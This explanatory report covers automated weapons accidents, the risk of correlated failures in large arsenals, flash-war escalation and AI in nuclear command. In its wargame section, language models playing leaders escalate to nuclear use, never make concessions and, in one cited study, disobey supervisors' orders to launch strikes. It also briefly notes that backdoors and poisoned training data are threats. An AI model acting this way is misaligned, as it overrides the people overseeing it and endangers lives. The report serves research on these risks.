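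Adding a human reviewer doesn't always lead to better decisions than the machine makes alone. Lushenko cites research in which people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two did alone. This can happen if reviewers reject good recommendations and accept bad ones.

A randomised trial with serving officers would be the best way to settle the question. It would use past cases where investigators later established what the target was. Some officers would judge the cases alone, others would use the software, and the researchers would also run the software by itself. Officers would need realistic workloads and deadlines, and the software would have to be wrong about as often as it is in real use. Researchers would count the wrong targets approved, the valid targets rejected and the total approved per day. The Australian experiment, which compared decisions made with correct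 labels, wrong labels and no labels, offers a starting point.

Choosing the cases would be difficult because armies often don't find out whom they have killed, and the cases they do resolve may be unusually clear or notorious. A trial based on them could make both the officers and the software look better or worse than they are in ordinary operations.

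## What accidents have automated weapons caused, and does scale make them worse?

The best-documented accidents with automated weapons involve air-defence weapons, whose crews often have a minute or less to notice a mistake, while analysts may have hours to notice that targeting software has picked the wrong building. Four shootings between 1988 and 2007 killed 302 people, through different combinations of broken parts, bad settings, stress and poor training. A larger arsenal gives such faults more chances to kill, but the greater danger is that thousands of identical weapons could fail together.

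### The airliner and the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air flight to Dubai took off from Bandar Abbas, which Iran's air force also used. The ship's Aegis system could track many aircraft at once and guide missiles against them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

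The radar picked up the airliner 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". About three minutes later, the identification supervisor wrongly announced that it was sending a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. It was sending only the ordinary code of a civilian flight. The supervisor had selected the airliner on his screen as it took off, but the range setting on his code reader didn't follow the target automatically, so the reader kept receiving signals from the area around the airfield. It had probably picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground.

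The crew sent repeated radio warnings and got no answer. One officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to show he had heard. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, an operator began reporting that it was descending towards the ship. The tapes show it was climbing the whole time. Rogers decided to fire less than four minutes after he first heard of a possible threat. Two missiles destroyed the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

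Aegis could not tell one type of aircraft from another, although Kahn and colleagues described the crew as rejecting the ship's correct identification. The system did display the right altitude, and the inquiry concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. Navy medical specialists thought that stress had led operators who were already sure they faced an F-14 to distort the evidence unconsciously. The officer who passed the false report to Rogers had the true altitude on his console and didn't check it. The ship's large screens, which Rogers was watching, couldn't show altitude.

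Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it settled the decision, since an attacker could also have struck from the airliner's real height. The captain of a nearby frigate had judged the same aircraft harmless, partly because its course would not bring it close to his ship.

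### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it needs an operator's permission to fire, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its main job was to stop ballistic missiles.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they did, killing both airmen in the jet.

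The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes. The Patriot computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of just those Iraq was known to have, so a descending jet could meet them. The Tornado's identification transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The Patriot battery lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal, and its communications equipment was still in transit from the US, which left the Patriot crew with a poor picture of the airspace. The US Army had trained Patriot crews to fire early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. US Central Command gave more weight to the transponder fault and found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*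 (2004).

Commanders then tried to give people a second look before each shot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a psychologist who led the US Army's later work on keeping Patriot operators alert, explains how this went wrong. The batteries stayed in automatic mode, but their launchers were put on standby so that the launchers couldn't fire. When radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready". He only wanted to prepare, but a launcher in automatic mode fires as soon as it is ready and has a target. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

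Paul Scharre writes in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that people were "in the loop" in both incidents. The Tornado's attackers chose to fire, but the officer in the F/A-18 case gave an order without realising that it would launch a missile, which is a very weak form of control. A military investigation nevertheless blamed operators at two Patriot batteries, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004). An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley, who had warned about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, thinks this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army taught them.

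The two shootdowns made up 18% of Patriot's engagements in the war, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the batteries also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and that none of those missiles did any damage. People made similar mistakes in the same war. In a third friendly-fire incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

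The 18% figure is also a poor measure of how often the system misjudged friendly aircraft, which flew about 41,000 sorties. Even a very accurate system can be dangerous when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. If Patriot had mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and almost a third of its warnings would have been wrong.

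Larger deployments make this worse because they create more possible encounters between batteries and friendly aircraft. With 60 batteries and 41,000 flights, there could be up to about 2.5 million such encounters, though most flights would never come near most batteries. Doubling both numbers would quadruple the possible encounters.

### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, South African soldiers were firing eight anti-aircraft guns, set in a line 20 metres apart, at ground targets on the Lohatla training range. The gun at the right-hand end stopped working, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. It then swung left and fired along the line, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15, according to the defence minister's account in the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007).

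The minister said the gun had fired 15 to 20 shots from one barrel in an eighth of a second. That would be at least 120 shots a second, which is implausibly fast for a gun of this size. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) gives a more believable figure of eight shells in two seconds.

Semono's *Lekota* (2008) reported that a board of inquiry had found a broken connection between the hand-control lever and the gearbox that turns the gun. The board and the police both ruled out negligence and software. Journalists had at first suspected a software fault, for example in The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007), but the minister said that all the guns were in manual mode that day, with their barrels clamped in position.

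Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, disagreed about the negligence. He said the gun seemed to have lacked end-stops, which would have stopped it from turning too far. He told ITWeb that he had seen one of these guns go out of control several times during trials, and had heard that the manufacturer warned against fully automating them. According to the Mail & Guardian, a spokesman for the minister said the full report was unlikely to be released, so outsiders could not check the board's reasoning.

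If the board was right, Lohatla is poor evidence about autonomous weapons, because the gun wasn't operating autonomously. But the board also found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type, so the weakness wasn't limited to one gun. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer hadn't told South Africa.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents however carefully people run them. He called these "normal accidents". These systems are complex, so their parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one step sets off the next before anyone can intervene.

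The F/A-18 shootdown fits this theory well. Radar interference, an automatic mode, launchers on standby and a missile with its own seeker combined so that an order to get ready led to a pilot's death. The standby rule was a safety measure, but it added a step that an officer misunderstood, which helped cause the next accident. If the board was right, Lohatla fits less well, because a single broken part explains it and an inspection could have found the fault.

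Perrow's theory is hard to test. Investigators can find a chain of interactions behind almost any disaster, and a system with a clean record may not have run long enough to have an accident. The theory also doesn't predict how often accidents will happen, which matters most to anyone deciding whether to buy a weapon. Hawley admits that specialists like him can predict what kinds of mistakes crews will make, but not how many or when.

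Other researchers point to organisations that run complex and dangerous systems with very few accidents, such as air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe call them high-reliability organisations. Staff in these organisations expect things to go wrong and look for small errors before they grow. If they can do this year after year, accidents in complex systems may be less inevitable than Perrow thought.

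Hawley writes that Patriot units were not high-reliability organisations in 2003 and still weren't in 2017. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had reduced its crews' training and experience. It drilled them in fixed procedures instead of difficult cases, and it moved people to other jobs before they became experts. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) found that officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles and had lost some of their skill at tracking everything else in the sky.

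Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, considers crews on the Navy's Aegis ships much closer to the high-reliability model than Patriot crews. This suggests that training and culture can make similar technology much safer. But the crew of the Vincennes, also an Aegis ship, made nearly the opposite mistake to the Patriot crews. They trusted each other's reports over correct data from the machine, so teaching crews to distrust automation wouldn't have saved the airliner.

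People also become highly reliable more easily at work they do every day. Air traffic controllers guide real aircraft on every shift and soon find out about their mistakes. A US general described the job of a Patriot crew as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Scharre told 80,000 Hours, which produces a podcast, that armed forces have rarely used the automatic modes of their air defences in conflicts, so a system's clean record may reflect how little it has been used.

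High reliability also requires many skilled people, and armies often automate to need fewer of them. An army that buys drones by the hundred thousand is unlikely to give each one an expert supervisor. Hawley warns that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

### Ten thousand copies of one mistake

Suppose an army has 10,000 identical weapons, and each has a 0.1% chance of malfunctioning on a given day. If the faults are independent, like random manufacturing defects, an average of 10,000 × 0.001, or 10, weapons will malfunction each day. The standard deviation, which measures how far the daily number typically differs from that average, is √(10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 3. On most days, between 4 and 16 weapons will malfunction, and the chance of more than 30 malfunctioning is below one in ten million.

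Now suppose the only fault is a flaw in the software that all the weapons share. Each day there is a 0.1% chance that something triggers the flaw and all 10,000 weapons malfunction. Otherwise, none do. The average is still 10 malfunctions a day, but the standard deviation is 10,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999), or about 316.

| | Independent faults | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average malfunctions per day | 10 | 10 |
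| Standard deviation | 3 | 316 |
| Chance that no weapon malfunctions | 0.0045% | 99.9% |
| Chance that all of them do | Practically zero | 0.1% |

An army can cope with ten malfunctions a day by keeping spares and staying clear of armed weapons, but not with 10,000 at once. If the weapons stop working, the country may be defenceless, and if they attack the wrong targets, they could kill thousands of people. A constant 0.1% daily chance of such a mass malfunction would mean about a 31% chance of at least one within a year.

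Real arsenals fall between these extremes because weapons share some faults but not others. If the failures of any two weapons have a correlation of ρ, the variance in the number of failures (the square of the standard deviation) is Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ], where N is the number of weapons and p is each one's chance of failing. A slight correlation therefore matters far more in a large arsenal than in a small one. A correlation of just 0.01 raises the standard deviation tenfold for 10,000 weapons, from 3 to 32, but by only about 40% for 100 weapons.

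Shared flaws are also harder to find. An army that tested 1,000 weapons with independent faults would see about one malfunction a day. But if the weapons share a flaw that appears only in heavy rain, testing 1,000 of them in sunshine is no more likely to reveal it than testing one. Testing rules, such as those in US policy, help most in finding shared flaws if they require varied conditions as well as large numbers of weapons.

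Even a few accidents can take a whole stock of weapons out of use, because commanders don't know which others have the same fault. South Africa withdrew all 48 of its guns after Lohatla. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Hawley writes that, luckily, there were no more missiles for it to shoot at.

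Identical programs given identical inputs will usually do the same thing, while soldiers given the same bad information will usually react in different ways, and some will ask questions. Soldiers can still fail together, since a false briefing can mislead a whole army, and Patriot crews had all learned to trust the same system. Buying several designs from different companies would reduce the risk of automated weapons failing together, though maintenance and training would cost more. It would help less if the designs used the same chips or training images.

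### Updates, intruders and unfamiliar conditions

A software update can fix a flaw in every weapon overnight, or introduce one just as fast. Sending each update to a hundred weapons first and waiting a week would catch many mistakes, but an army whose drones are crashing because the enemy has changed its jamming will be reluctant to wait.

Hackers could be more dangerous than accidental flaws because they can choose when the weapons fail. An accidental flaw with a 0.1% chance of appearing each day would probably not appear on the first day of an invasion, but an enemy who had planted a flaw would have strong reason to trigger it then. Scharre warns that enemies could corrupt an AI system's training data, hide backdoors in the system, or plant false information in sources the system uses.

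Malicious code can also spread much further than its makers intend. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon aimed at Iran's nuclear centrifuges, had infected computers in 150 countries by 2010, although its safeguards prevented damage outside its target. Russia's NotPetya, which had no such safeguards, spread beyond its Ukrainian targets in 2017 and caused $10 billion in damage. Neither was built to take over weapons. Keeping weapons off networks would make them harder to infect but slower to repair.

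Unfamiliar conditions can make every copy of a program fail, even without an attack. If a program learned to recognise tanks from pictures that included few tanks in snow, the first snowfall could confuse every drone that uses it. Hawley calls systems brittle if they handle unusual or ambiguous situations badly. Patriot's automatic mode was brittle partly because its engineers had adapted it from Safeguard, an American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot had to work much lower, in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

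The Russian drone that failed to get around a building in Zaporizhzhia may be a recent example of brittleness. The drone's stored images of the area might not have included the building, or it might have steered badly for some other reason. One crash can't show whether other drones of its type have the same weakness.

### When would runaway weapons stop?

Weapons that people can no longer control still need fuel, ammunition and maintenance. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that this limits the damage such weapons can do, so a single runaway weapon is more like an industrial accident than a catastrophe. The gun at Lohatla stopped firing when it ran out of ammunition, according to The Register. A loitering munition destroys itself in its first attack, or comes down within hours if it finds no target.

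This argument works well for one weapon but is much weaker for a large arsenal. If a shared flaw sent 10,000 armed drones after the wrong targets, they could make 10,000 attacks before any needed new supplies. If one attack in five killed one person, 2,000 people would die, perhaps within an hour. Storing most drones without batteries or warheads would be a cheap precaution. With only 200 ready to fly, the same flaw could cause at most 200 attacks before someone prepared more.

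Fuel does not limit weapons that wait for their targets, as landmines do. A sentry gun connected to the electricity grid could stay active until someone cut the power or it ran out of ammunition. The need for maintenance protects people only if technicians realise something is wrong and stop work. Patriot crews kept their batteries running after the Tornado shootdown because they still had to defend against missiles. If machines took over the loading, charging and repairs, there might be no technicians left to stop work.

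Dubber and Lazar are more worried about software that carries out cyberattacks by itself. It needs no ammunition, and it can copy itself onto other people's computers and use their electricity. If it attacked power stations or water systems, it could keep doing damage long after a drone would have crashed. And if another country mistook a weapon's malfunction for an attack and fired back, the killing would not stop when that weapon ran out of fuel.

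## Could automated weapons escalate a crisis before people can stop it?

A malfunction in one country's weapons could set off a flash war if another country's weapons responded automatically. In a flash war, automated systems on opposing sides start or widen the fighting faster than people can intervene. No flash war is known to have happened. The danger seems greatest when opposing weapons are already within range of each other and can fire without permission. However, most of the evidence comes from games, and leaders have tended to react more calmly to losing drones than to losing people.

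### Ninety rounds in fifteen minutes

Suppose two navies are watching each other in a narrow strait, with their guns and drones in automatic mode. A drone drifts off course towards an enemy ship, and the ship's gun shoots it down. Nearby drones are programmed to attack any radar that directs fire at them, so they dive at the ship, and the rest of the ship's fleet launches its own drones. Every weapon has followed its rules, and nobody has decided to start a battle. Testing might not have revealed the problem. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that even if a military's systems work well in its own tests, it doesn't know how they might interact with the enemy's.

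Leaders might need 15 minutes to find out what has happened, consult each other and give an order. Automated systems that respond every 10 seconds would respond 90 times in that period. If each response were 5% stronger than the one before, the fighting would become about 81 times as intense (1.05^90). If each were 5% weaker, it would fall to about 1% of its original intensity.

Caution on one side may not stop the growth. If one country's weapons respond with 90% of the force they have just faced, and the other's respond with 120%, each pair of responses multiplies the force by 0.9 × 1.2, or 1.08. After 45 pairs, the force would be about 32 times as great.

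Real weapons would often run out of ammunition before the fighting grew that much. Many are also too slow to respond every 10 seconds. Scharre points out that missiles may take 20 minutes to arrive, so exchanging salvos could take several hours, and that even a rapid invasion takes days. The 10-second pace is more realistic for guns, jammers and small drones that are already close together, or for cyberattacks, which have disabled Ukrainian networks within seconds. Leaders could probably still intervene in a long-range missile exchange, but weapons might already have sunk a ship in the first few minutes, making a wider war harder to avoid.

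Leaders in past crises had more time. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the Cold War superpowers kept proxy wars from growing into direct conflict partly because they had hours to decide. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers held 43 hours of recorded meetings.

### What stopped the crash of 2010

Financial markets have already had a crisis that moved faster than people could follow. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares lost almost 1,000 points, about 9% of its value, and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. A large automated sale of futures contracts helped set off the fall, and other trading programs sped it up by selling in response.

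An automatic circuit breaker at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then halted trading in the main futures contract for five seconds. Prices began to recover soon after. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, and regulators introduced more circuit breakers.

A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone and cancel trades afterward, but two countries at war have no equivalent authority that can stop both sides at once, and deaths can't be reversed. Traders also want the market to survive, whereas a country that is winning may not want a pause. A government could build a circuit breaker into its own weapons, for example by making each one stop after three shots until a person lets it continue. But if the enemy's weapons kept firing during the pause, the government could lose the battle.

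### The fear of waiting

Laird (2020), in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*, argues that a country facing very fast weapons may strike first because it expects to be much weaker if it waits. Once fighting has begun, fear of losing very quickly could push it to escalate, possibly to using nuclear weapons.

Suppose a government rates the harm from a war it starts at 50 and the harm from a war the enemy starts at 90. If it strikes first, it suffers 50 for certain. If it waits, its expected harm is 90 times the chance that the enemy will attack. Striking first looks better only if that chance is above 50/90, or about 56%. If autonomous weapons raise the harm from being hit first to 200, the threshold falls to 25%. The enemy can do the same calculation, which gives each side more reason to expect an attack.

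Some automated weapons might make a crisis less likely to escalate. An enemy could destroy a few large air bases in a surprise attack much more easily than 10,000 small drones hidden in sheds. A country with the drones would have less reason to act quickly, as long as it could still command them after an attack.

Competition over speed could also remove people from decisions without anyone wanting that. Scharre recalls that Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, asked how America would respond if its rivals' machines made worse but faster decisions. CNAS (2021) reports that Chinese scholars use the term battlefield "singularity" for the point at which combat becomes too fast for people to control. Scharre thinks something like this could take 30 or 40 years to happen on a large scale, though he expects it much sooner in cyberspace.

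### Misread signals and automatic retaliation

Governments in a crisis communicate partly through what their forces do. Pulling ships back can be an offer to talk. Laird warns that weapons programmed to exploit every opportunity might treat such a withdrawal as a chance to attack. They might also mistake a show of strength, meant as a warning, for preparation for an assault. Engineers could program weapons to hold fire whenever the enemy does, but an enemy who knew this could stop firing just to reload.

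People can misread fast attacks too. Laird imagines NATO trying to expel a Russian invasion force from the Baltic states in about 2030. NATO sends swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic Sea. It sees this as part of a conventional campaign, but Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same networks, so Moscow may fear that NATO is trying to disarm them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a similar danger if an AI system has permission to attack satellites that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Ordinary missiles could cause the same misunderstandings, but faster attacks would leave less time to clear them up.

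A government can also set its weapons to strike back automatically. An artillery battery, for instance, might fire at the source of any incoming shell. This could discourage attacks, because the enemy couldn't hope that a nervous politician would call off the response. But the battery would also fire back if the shell had been launched by mistake, or by an armed group that wanted to start a war between two countries.

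### People and language models at war

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) used a wargame to explore how AI and autonomous systems might affect a conventional conflict. Players set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve and commitment, and the systems' speed led to unintended escalation. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly those meant to calm a conflict. The game suggests that a country could make its weapons more autonomous to look determined and then lose control of what followed, though one exploratory game can't show how likely this is.

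Other researchers have had language models play the leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues used eight copies of one model to run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each copy chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. They tested each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios and scored every action for severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

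All five models escalated at the start, even in a scenario with no initial conflict. In that scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02, and it used nuclear weapons in about one in 500 of its actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used them. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7% of its actions and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it." These models are now old, and Rivera and colleagues warned that the wording of the models' instructions probably affected the results. The researchers had also given some countries conflicting goals, so the scenario without an initial conflict wasn't entirely neutral.

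The study also had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same crisis to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to three language models, which simulated teams of people. In this crisis, Chinese militia boats surrounded an American aircraft carrier group near Taiwan. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then accidentally killed some of the Chinese crews, and the teams had to decide what to do next.

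Lamparth and colleagues compared how often human experts and models chose each of 21 actions. They found no significant difference on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models matched the experts less closely. The models weren't consistently more aggressive than the experts, although later writers have sometimes summarised the study that way. All three were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the new weapon choose targets automatically.

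The models were poor at imitating different kinds of people. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results. Telling the experts that the weapon was more accurate, or its crew better trained, had no significant effect on their recommendations either.

### Payne's nuclear games

Newer models were no more peaceful. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 models released after most of those in Rivera's study. In the simulations, models disobeyed their supervisors' orders and launched nuclear strikes, and better reasoning didn't prevent this.

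In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

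Payne gave each option a hidden score. Scores of 450 or above counted as at least tactical nuclear use (nuclear weapons used on the battlefield). Threats to destroy the enemy's homeland started at 850, and all-out nuclear war was 1,000. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached these levels.

| Model | 450 or above | 850 or above | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
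| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne reports that 95% of games involved tactical nuclear use. That may be slightly too high, because a threat against the enemy's homeland scores at least 850, so a model that made such a threat without firing anything would also count as having passed 450, the threshold for tactical use. Still, the models used nuclear weapons often, and they never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

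Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 escalate much further. Its highest action typically scored 175, a level for nuclear posturing, in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios might explain part of the difference.

Payne also included accidents in the games. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more severe than the model had chosen, and the opponent couldn't tell when this was accidental. In one game, GPT-5.2 had often done less than it announced, and Gemini predicted that it would stop short of nuclear weapons on the final turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose a nuclear campaign against military targets, which an accident turned into all-out war. GPT-5.2's other all-out war was also caused by an accident, while Gemini's was deliberate.

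Accidents occurred in 86% of games, but that figure mostly reflects the rules. If each nuclear-level action has a 10% chance of going wrong, 20 such actions will produce at least one accident about 88% of the time.

The scoring also rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more severe action generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough won the game. A model that made concessions would usually lose territory, which may explain why none did. Payne didn't test human players under the same rules, so the games can't show whether people would have behaved differently. He acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and companies have since replaced all three models with newer ones.

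### From language models to weapons

A Phalanx gun or a Harpy drone doesn't weigh its country's reputation or plan a bluff, so Payne's games provide little evidence about how such weapons would behave in a crisis. A better test would connect the software of two opposing arsenals in a simulator, but neither country would share its code with the other.

The games are more relevant to software that advises people. American forces reportedly used Claude within Maven to help plan strikes on Iran, and a staff officer could ask a similar model how to respond to the loss of a ship. If the model's list of options never includes a concession, a tired leader choosing from it may not think of one. The apparent effect of deadlines is also worrying, because adding "we must decide by midnight" to a question might produce much more aggressive advice.

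The leader could still reject that advice, a step the games did not include. The best evidence on what leaders would do comes from studies of people.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran seven short games with 28 players who had military experience. In each game, an enemy had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a friendly country, and a team had 30 minutes to recommend a response. The aircraft was an unarmed drone in four games and a plane with four people on board in the other three.

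None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, but all three that lost a crew did. If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes whatever they had lost, the chance that those three would be the ones that lost a crew is 1 in 35. The players' discussions also differed, with one who had lost a drone asking, "Where do you bury the survivors?" and one who had lost a crew saying, "The gloves are off."

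In a survey of 158 US officers, respondents also supported weaker responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived. *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, from the MIT Security Studies Program, quotes Lin-Greenberg's later argument that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", meaning extra steps short of war.

Similarly, on 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth $130 million. Tensions were already high because President Trump had withdrawn from the nuclear agreement with Iran. The US responded with a cyberattack instead of bombing, and Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board. The World (2022) concludes that because the aircraft was a drone, the incident didn't start a wider war.

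But the US came close to bombing Iran. Trump tweeted the next day that he had stopped planned strikes ten minutes before they were due, after hearing that they would kill about 150 people, which he thought was out of proportion to the loss of a drone. If the response had been automatic, he would not have had time to stop it.

Lin-Greenberg's games also involved a single unarmed aircraft and no enemy who could respond to the players' decisions. He expects that repeated losses could lead to stronger retaliation. In another of his games, players were more willing to shoot down drones because they expected little response, so there may be more incidents even if each one is less dangerous. The evidence is about the loss of a drone, whereas an autonomous drone that killed a ship's crew would give the other side deaths to avenge.

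Unplanned escalation would still be a danger without automation. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Soviet officers shot down an American plane without permission from Moscow and nearly provoked strikes on Cuba. Kennedy had time to hold back, as Trump did in 2019 after Iran shot down an American drone. People are therefore most likely to prevent a war after the loss of a drone when the fighting is slow enough for them to choose restraint.

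### Petrov's five missiles

A government warned of a nuclear attack may have only minutes to respond. If it fears losing its missiles in their silos, it may plan to launch them before the attack arrives. This policy, called launch on warning, could start a nuclear war if the alarm is false.

One night in September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the US had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty near Moscow, knew the system was new and didn't fully trust it. He also thought an American surprise attack would involve far more than five missiles. He called ground radar operators, who saw nothing, and told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. He later said he had thought the chance of a real attack was about 50%. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the alarm.

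Petrov's job was to report what he saw, and he couldn't launch anything himself. Another officer might have passed on the warning without starting a war, because people higher up would still have had to believe it. But Petrov's report gave them a reason to wait.

This kind of judgement is hard to program because what an alarm means depends on the political situation. Suppose a system detects every real attack and gives a false alarm one night in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary night is one in 100,000, an alarm means about a 1% chance that missiles are coming. If a crisis has raised the chance of an attack to one in 100, the same alarm means a 91% chance. Nobody can measure the chance of an attack accurately, and a machine-learning system has no real surprise nuclear attacks to learn from.

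More data wouldn't always help a warning system recognize a false alarm. In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into an American warning computer, which showed a realistic attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have treated the attack as real, because the tape imitated what every sensor would show. Scharre's example is VRYAN, a Soviet computer system of the 1980s that looked for signs of a coming American attack, such as growing stocks in blood banks. Soviet intelligence rewarded its agents for sending reports, so they filled the system with worthless ones.

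### Perimeter

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation even if an American attack killed its leaders. By most accounts, the leadership would switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it lost contact with the high command, it would pass the authority to launch to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country, broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles. Some accounts describe Perimeter as fully automatic, but in most of them the officers made the final decision to launch.

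Perimeter may have made a mistaken war less likely in one respect, because a leader who was unsure about a warning could switch the system on and wait, confident that the country would retaliate if the attack proved real. But the officers in the bunker would have had little information beyond the system's output, and refusing to launch would have meant overriding it during what looked like a nuclear war. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so it couldn't deter enemies who didn't know it existed.

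Automatic retaliation may be a more effective threat if the enemy knows about it. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that people may find nuclear threats more credible when an automated system stands behind them, because the side making the threat has less chance to back down. That could tempt a government to give up control.

A RAND paper (2020) describes Status-6, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone that would cross the ocean at perhaps 100 kilometres an hour to retaliate against the US. It would need some autonomy because communicating underwater is difficult. A voyage of 6,000 kilometres would take 60 hours at that speed, so leaders would have time to change their minds but might have no reliable way to call the drone back.

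### AI in nuclear command

Few people want a computer to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and several nuclear powers have pledged to leave that decision to people. The harder question is how much AI should shape the information those people receive. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) found no evidence that any country intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he considered it almost certain that countries would use AI in connected systems.

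Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, worries that an error could spread through this network without anyone noticing. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command and communications, and many intelligence and conventional systems supply them with information. An AI program might misidentify a truck as a missile launcher, and a language model might then repeat the mistake in a summary for the president. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up decision-making but that the AI would remain subordinate to people.

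AI could also reduce some nuclear risks. It might predict when parts of a missile will fail, or quickly work out why two sensors disagree, which would give leaders more time to think. However, if AI helped a country find its enemy's missile submarines, the enemy might fear losing its ability to retaliate and feel more pressure to strike first. Changing the weapons could sometimes help more than changing the software. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* points out that a country without missiles in vulnerable silos would have less reason to launch on warning.

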